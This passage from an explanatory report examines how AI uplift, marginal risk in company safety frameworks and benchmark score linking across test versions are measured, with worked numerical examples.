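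*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, found much more uplift on work done at a computer. Fifty-seven novices worked on problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten alternated between working with and without models, and the other 47 worked under only one condition. Controls could search the web but had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out its AI Overview. The main models were o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through.

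The study's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as controls, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds, because the largest improvement on any single benchmark was about fourfold. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and their ratio can be much larger than the ratio of success rates. In the invented first trial, the odds ratio would be 6 and the ratio of success rates 3.

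Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts had worked without models and spent only 15 to 30 minutes on each question, so this doesn't show that a novice with a model beats an expert with one.

Both teams kept AI out of the controls' search results, so their baseline is a person without AI. That works well for tracking AI's total effect, because a later trial can apply the same restrictions, but it doesn't show what one more model adds for people who already use others. Four of the 76 controls in the laboratory trial admitted to occasionally using AI tools despite the restrictions, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

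### METR's developers who wouldn't work without AI

A control group also needs people willing to work without AI. METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon chart, had trouble finding them among software developers.

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025. Fortune reports that 16 experienced developers took part, and a participant's account on domenic.me gives the number of tasks as 246. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

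METR began a second trial that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these early results, where a minus sign means that AI saved time:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

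The 37-point improvement in AI's measured effect in under a year may not reflect the real change, because the mix of developers and tasks also changed. More developers now declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and these were the people who expected the most from it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided issues that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2.

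Suppose developers have 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The true average saving is 23%. If the developers withhold half of the tasks with the 50% saving, the trial measures a saving of 16%, and if they withhold all of them, it measures 5%.

Developers also abandoned some tasks after METR assigned them to the condition without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks in that condition. If developers mostly abandon the slow tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved. It thinks AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

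AI's growing popularity is only one cause of these problems. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. Developers may also be out of practice at working without AI, which would bias the results in the other direction.

In February 2026 METR set out several options for a new design:

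- Shorter trials, perhaps with higher pay, could make people more willing to follow the rules.
- Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding their own, but METR would lose the first trial's link to work they had chosen themselves.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the selection of tasks. However, even more developers might refuse, and the trial would be worse at detecting an effect.

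METR also plans to use surveys and records of ordinary work. These don't require anyone to give up AI, but they make it harder to know how long the same work would have taken without it.

### Safety rules that refer to rivals

AI companies use similar comparisons when they decide which safeguards a model needs. *Marginal risk* is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk at some baseline, while *absolute risk* is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. It also reports that, of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, at least six referred to competitors' models in them, explicitly or implicitly.

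| Company | Version | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | "based partly on a marginal risk analysis" |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" |
| Meta | February 2025 | "uniquely enable" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | "currently available open-weights models" |
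| Amazon | February 2025 | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

The clauses differ in strength. Google DeepMind's lets it weaken a model's protection against theft if comparable public models have weaker security. Amazon's doesn't mention rivals' models, though "existing tools" could include them. Meta's may be the most permissive, because a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario wouldn't occur without that particular model. A second, equally dangerous model might therefore never qualify.

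OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. It applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause may soon change, since the company said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify the new model's cybersecurity risk.

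Anthropic has changed its position the most. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. The May 2025 version still required safeguards, but Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower" them if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

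Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, sets extra requirements when the company relies on marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from the industry's AI is high but goes ahead partly because of what others are doing, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and how that comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

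Comparisons with rivals can also make Anthropic's rules stricter. If the company has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Both commitments require good information about competitors, which Anthropic expects it often won't have.

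The policy also leaves the company free to stop for other reasons. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company whose policy refers to rivals can therefore still act alone, but the decision depends more on its own judgment than it did under the original commitment.

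### The argument for marginal risk

The argument for these clauses is that a release matters only for the risk it adds. Suppose anyone can download a rival's model that gives an attacker a 60% chance of success. A company with an equally capable model could add stricter filters, but the attacker would use the rival's model and still succeed 60% of the time. The filters would also block some honest customers' requests.

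Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has much data for estimating their probability, but researchers can give two groups different tools and compare the results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. It adds that thresholds should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

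Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument against unconditional promises, although Anthropic wrote in the same policy that the situation had not yet arisen.

Williams and colleagues point out that a second risky model adds little risk only if attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. The last condition seems unlikely to hold when the models have different strengths. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, a second model with weak protections exposes more users to harm.

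The risk of losing control of a model can add up in the same way. If each of five companies runs a model with an independent 1% chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%. A rule that blocks a new model only if it is more dangerous than the existing ones would allow all five.

The company also has to judge its rival correctly. It may know little about the rival's protections, and it has a commercial reason to think they are weak. Published scores may not help much, since companies often don't identify the exact model snapshot that produced a safety result. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hadn't settled whether its own model had crossed a danger threshold, so judging another company's model with confidence would be even harder.

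### How small increases accumulate

Suppose each company follows a rule that its new model may increase risk by at most 10% over what is already available. Five releases in a row use the full allowance:

| Release | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% |

After five releases that each raise risk by 10%, risk is 61% above its starting level (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), yet every release passes. A limit of 25% above the starting level would have stopped the third release. Each release raises the baseline for every company, so risk grows faster with more companies. If six companies each made four such releases in a year, risk would rise almost tenfold.

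The main objection to using rivals' models as the baseline is that every model may look safe when judged only by the risk it adds, while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives this warning and finds that developers were inconsistent about whether their baseline included existing AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies have no common baseline, so readers can't add up the increases that different companies report.

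The arithmetic shows what the rule permits and doesn't predict what will happen. Many releases may add nothing for an attacker, and better defences can lower the total. But a company that records only the latest increase wouldn't notice if the total was rising.

Safeguards can also weaken suddenly. If one company drops its protections, others may lower theirs to compete, and their clauses allow it. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer only partly limits the damage. If the weakest company's safeguards stop 40% of attacks and OpenAI's stop 90%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stop 45% and still keep this promise. Its separate condition about overall risk would have to prevent the cut.

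Williams and colleagues compare the problem to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine. Some courts would still hold every operator liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm that all of them helped to cause.

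### Fixed limits and frozen dates

One reply is to set a fixed limit on absolute risk. The fifth release in the example would then face the same limit as the first, and a company couldn't use a rival's carelessness to justify exceeding it. But fixed limits have drawbacks, which led companies to use marginal risk instead. Nobody can measure a small chance of catastrophe precisely, and a company that respects the limit may fall behind one that ignores it. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes this as a choice between standards that could handicap careful developers and standards that allow "risk creep".

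A limit on the whole industry would deal with the competitive problem, but someone would have to enforce it. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Its current policy requires its reports to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its protections, even when a comparison with rivals supports going ahead. Readers can then at least see whether that risk is rising.

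Another reply is to keep measuring marginal risk but fix the baseline at a particular date. Anthropic does this for one threshold, on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It asks whether a model could replace experts a team would otherwise need, and its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Later releases by rivals don't raise that baseline, but they can still affect what Anthropic decides to do once a model crosses the threshold.

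A frozen baseline becomes harder to reproduce every year because providers retire old models, search engines add AI, and people forget how they used to work. The baseline also becomes less useful for individual decisions. If a dangerous ability is already common, every new model will be far above the 2023 level, even one that adds nothing to what attackers can get elsewhere.

Some baselines are hypothetical. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on whether AI has doubled the speed of AI progress. Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year and would have slowed to 4 without AI's help, but AI has kept it at 10. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Under the July 2026 wording, this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the new speed must also be double the fastest sustained speed from before AI contributed much. Anthropic's reasoning is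 that the threshold should catch progress that is speeding up dramatically, not progress that is holding steady. The historical comparison is easier to check, but it can miss a large contribution from AI if other sources of progress are declining.

An uplift trial with three groups could measure both kinds of marginal risk. In the opening example, people with no AI would succeed 20% of the time, people with the AI already available 40%, and people who also had the new model 60%. Researchers could then report that existing AI adds 20 points and the new model another 20. But a third group would require about 50% more participants, and the laboratory trial was already too small with two groups. The people without AI would probably be the hardest to recruit, as METR found.

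## Joining scores from different versions of a test

Test makers replace questions and companies retire models, so a chart covering several years usually combines scores from tests that no longer match. Exam designers face the same problem, and they use *linking* to convert scores from one version's scale to another's. In *The AI Progress Number*, the blogger datamager gives the example of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose questions change every year but whose scores from 2015 and 2025 are comparable.

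### Linking through shared models or shared questions

Suppose a benchmark's maintainers replace version 1 with a harder version 2 while three old models are still available. They can link the versions in four steps:

1. Run the three old models on version 2, using exactly the snapshots that took version 1.
2. Subtract each model's version 2 score from its version 1 score.
3. Check that the differences agree.
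4. Add the average difference to every version 2 score.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Model B | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Model C | 60 | 45 | 15 |

The maintainers add 15 points to version 2 scores, so a new model that scores 55 on version 2 gets 70 on the old scale. The 15 points also include the effect of any change to the harness or grader made at the same time.

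The link fails if a shared model has changed. Suppose C's name is an alias that now points to a better model, which scores 57 on version 2. The differences are then 15, 15 and 3, which average 11, so every converted score is 4 points too low. On a chart, this would look like a slowdown across the whole field. The median difference would still be 15, so it helps to have several shared models. If C were the only one, the maintainers would add 3 points, and the new model would get 58 and seem worse than the old C.

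The shift may also vary with ability. Suppose the same three models score 25, 40 and 55 on version 2, which is 15, 10 and 5 points below their old scores. A new model scores 70 on version 2. Adding the average difference of 10 puts it at 80 on the old scale, while a straight line through the three pairs of scores puts it at 70. Progress since C is therefore 20 points by the first method and 10 by the second. The line fits the old models better, but the new model is stronger than all of them, and no model that strong has taken both versions to confirm that the line continues that far.

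Even a sound link adds some error. If each of the three differences has a standard error of 4 points, their average has a standard error of 2.3 points. Testing more new models doesn't reduce this error, because every converted score contains it. After four switches in a row, it doubles to 4.6 points.

Maintainers can instead keep some questions in both versions. Suppose they keep 50, and an old model got 60% of them right while a new one gets 72%. This method uses the old model's stored answers, so it works even after the provider has retired that model. But the standard error of the 12-point lead is about 9 points if the errors are independent. The kept questions are also the ones most likely to have leaked. If the new model got five of them right only because the answers had leaked, its real lead is 2 points.

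### When the reference model changes

Some tests report how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed reference model. AlpacaEval first used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the reference, then a GPT-4 Turbo snapshot in version 2.0. Arena-Hard's first version used the March 2023 GPT-4, while version 2.0 uses o3-mini for most questions and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. A 50% win rate means something different after each switch.

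The Bradley-Terry formula behind the Arena's ratings can convert win rates against the old reference into win rates against the new one. If the new reference beats the old one 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. A model's odds against the new reference are then its odds against the old one divided by 9.

| Win rate against the old reference | Win rate against the new one | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 49 points |
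| 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 95% | 68% | 27 points |

No fixed number of points would convert all three win rates. Dividing the odds works only if the judge's choices follow the formula. They may not if, for example, the judge favours answers written in its own style, which would help some models more than others. Maintainers can check this by running a few other models against both references.

A score can also depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) measures how repetitive models' writing is. The benchmark's website rescales each measure between the best and worst models currently listed, so adding a model can change the others' scores. The same system scored 24.6 when 18 models were listed and 21.8 when 39 were. The paper avoids this problem by scoring against fixed targets, including statistics from human writing that predates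 ChatGPT.

### Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on several tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 on October 27. The new version added FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which measures performance on scientific work at a command line. It removed tests of office work, scientific programming and long documents, and replaced three others with revised versions. The unchanged tests make up only 35% of the new index.

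Two versions of a test may not share a scale even if one model gets the same score on both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, and 58 again on version 5, but the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 behind. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights weren't out yet. Among models with released weights, the gap was 26 points.

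Even within a single model, the gap between effort settings widened from version 4.3 to version 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 20 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort on version 4.3, and 29 points higher on version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap grew from 10 points to 20. A correction between versions that was right for Sonnet at maximum effort would therefore be 9 points wrong at low effort.

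The revised tests help explain why the shift isn't constant. Artificial Analysis shortened its physics test from 70 questions to 40 by removing those that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. Suppose one model can solve all 30 removed questions and 20 of the remaining 40, while a weaker model can solve only 6 of the removed questions and none of the rest. The first model's score falls from 71% to 50%, and the second's falls from 9% to zero.

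Earlier switches also had uneven effects. Under version 4.0, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57, according to a copy of the leaderboard in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). Under version 4.1, Opus scored 56 in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and Gemini scored 46 in Artificial Analysis' launch post for that version (2026). Opus's lead therefore grew from 4 points to 10. The switch to version 4.0 had a larger effect, lowering the top score from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

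These comparisons are possible only for models that took both versions. Globaia, which runs a dashboard on AI risk, stopped using the index in November 2026 because only the newest models were re-scored for version 5, so the index could no longer show progress since 2023. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, which Epoch AI also uses.

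### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins 41 benchmarks

Item response theory estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tests together. Epoch AI applies it to 41 benchmarks, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind, whose models the index scores, funded that paper and co-wrote it, but Epoch AI owns the index. The method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows this curve:

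**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Software searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the recorded scores.

In this invented example, α is 1 for both tests, and only the middle model took both:

| | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
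|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | – | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New model | – | 73% | 4 |

1. Set the old model's capability to 0. It scores 50% on the easy test, so that test's difficulty is also 0.
2. The middle model's 88% on the easy test puts its capability at 2.
3. Its 27% on the hard test means that the test's difficulty is 1 higher than its capability, or 3.
4. The new model's 73% on the hard test puts it 1 above that difficulty, at 4.

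The curve also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for the old model on the hard test and 98% for the new one on the easy test. Unlike adding a constant, the method allows for scores bunching near zero and 100%. But it depends entirely on the middle model, the only one that took both tests.

The real index has many overlapping models, and Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so a change in the raw capability estimate for either one can move other models' scores. Suppose their raw estimates are 0 and 2, and a newer model's is 3, which gives the newer model a score of 160. If later results lower GPT-5's raw estimate to 1.8, GPT-5 stays at 150, but the newer model rises to about 163. Epoch AI warns that scores can shift slightly even for models with no new results, because it fits all the data together.

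The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that this assumption fails when people are added to the scale. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science, while many models do the opposite. The assumption works better for models alone. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found that a single factor explained 74.5% of the variation that twelve benchmarks had in common. Using several factors predicted scores on a withheld benchmark slightly better than using one, but one factor did better with some prediction methods.

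The method also works poorly when a model has nearly solved the available tests. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* used a simplified version of the index to estimate a hypothetical model's position from its score on one benchmark. The estimate was precise to within 0.75 points when the score was middling, but only to within 4 points when it was 95%. An error of 4 points is large, since 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index.

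Linking can't remove the effect of training for particular benchmarks either. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than developers of closed models, which would make the gap between the two look smaller than it is. Developers may also report only their best results, so Epoch AI adds scores from its own tests and from independent leaderboards.

Rankings can be stable even when measured trends aren't. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar model to estimate how fast AI prices fall at a constant level of quality. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the AI models' ranking (a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the estimated trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a full estimate of a 0.73 fall. The trend depends on the distances between the models, which changed even though their order hardly did.

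### METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, called AECI. METR examined it using internal data and staff interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

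The acceleration of 1.9 is a ratio of two growth rates, so it is affected by errors in old scores but not by the choice of fixed points on the scale. For example, if measured scores rose by 16 points in the earlier period but the first score was 4 points too high, the true rise would be 20 points and the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

METR's estimate dropped to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

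The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 matters because Anthropic's safety policy asks whether AI has doubled the speed of AI progress. METR's figures measure total acceleration, and METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

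### What the safeguards cost

A content hash, the kind of code that Replicate uses to identify its deployments, can also identify a test or a table of results. Zhu's study of capability factors used a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 6, 2026, and recorded its hash. If anyone alters a score in the file, the hash no longer matches. Keeping such a record requires little more than storage and, if the file is to be public, permission to share it. But a matching hash doesn't show that the scores are correct, and outsiders can't use a hash to identify a closed model.

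Dating results takes little effort, but it leaves gaps. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) describes a gallery of language models that stores scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately, each with its collection date. If a model has no version 5.0 score, the gallery shows "N/A" instead of the old number. Of 87 models with a matching Artificial Analysis page, only 15 had a version 5.0 score on November 2, 2026. The dates keep readers from comparing scores from different versions, but they don't provide a way to convert one version's scores to the other's.

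Continued access to retired models makes conversion possible, and it matters for graders as well as the models being tested. Artificial Analysis had to replace two graders during version 4.0 because the models it used had been deprecated. For a simulated customer in another test, it chose an open-weight Qwen model so that the same version would stay available. An open model may be a worse grader than the best closed one, but keeping a closed model available requires its provider to reserve expensive chips for something few customers use. Neither solution removes a newer model's information advantage.

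Overlap runs, which test models on both versions before a switch, are the only one of these safeguards that measures the shift directly. They can be expensive: Artificial Analysis spent $8,708 running Opus 5.5 on version 4.3.2, so ten shared models at that price would cost about $87,000, though most cost less. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its graders in August, most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. An overlap run with one typical model would have missed that larger shift. Overlap runs also can't correct for leaked questions or for a developer's choice of its best variant.

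Maintainers can avoid some of this work by changing the test less often, but then the test may become too easy for leading models. Artificial Analysis (2026) held back updates to keep its index stable through several major launches. By September it was removing GPQA Diamond, a science test that models had nearly solved.

On July 8, 2026, Google moved Android Bench, its test of Android programming, to a new harness called Harbor, added eight models and archived six older ones, according to the test's changelog. The changelog gives no scores from models run in both harnesses, so a reader can't tell how much of a new model's lead over an archived one comes from the change of harness. Two of the archived models, GPT OSS 120B and 20B, have public weights, and the test's dataset is available on Harbor. Anyone with the hardware can run those two in the new harness and compare the results with their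 archived scores.
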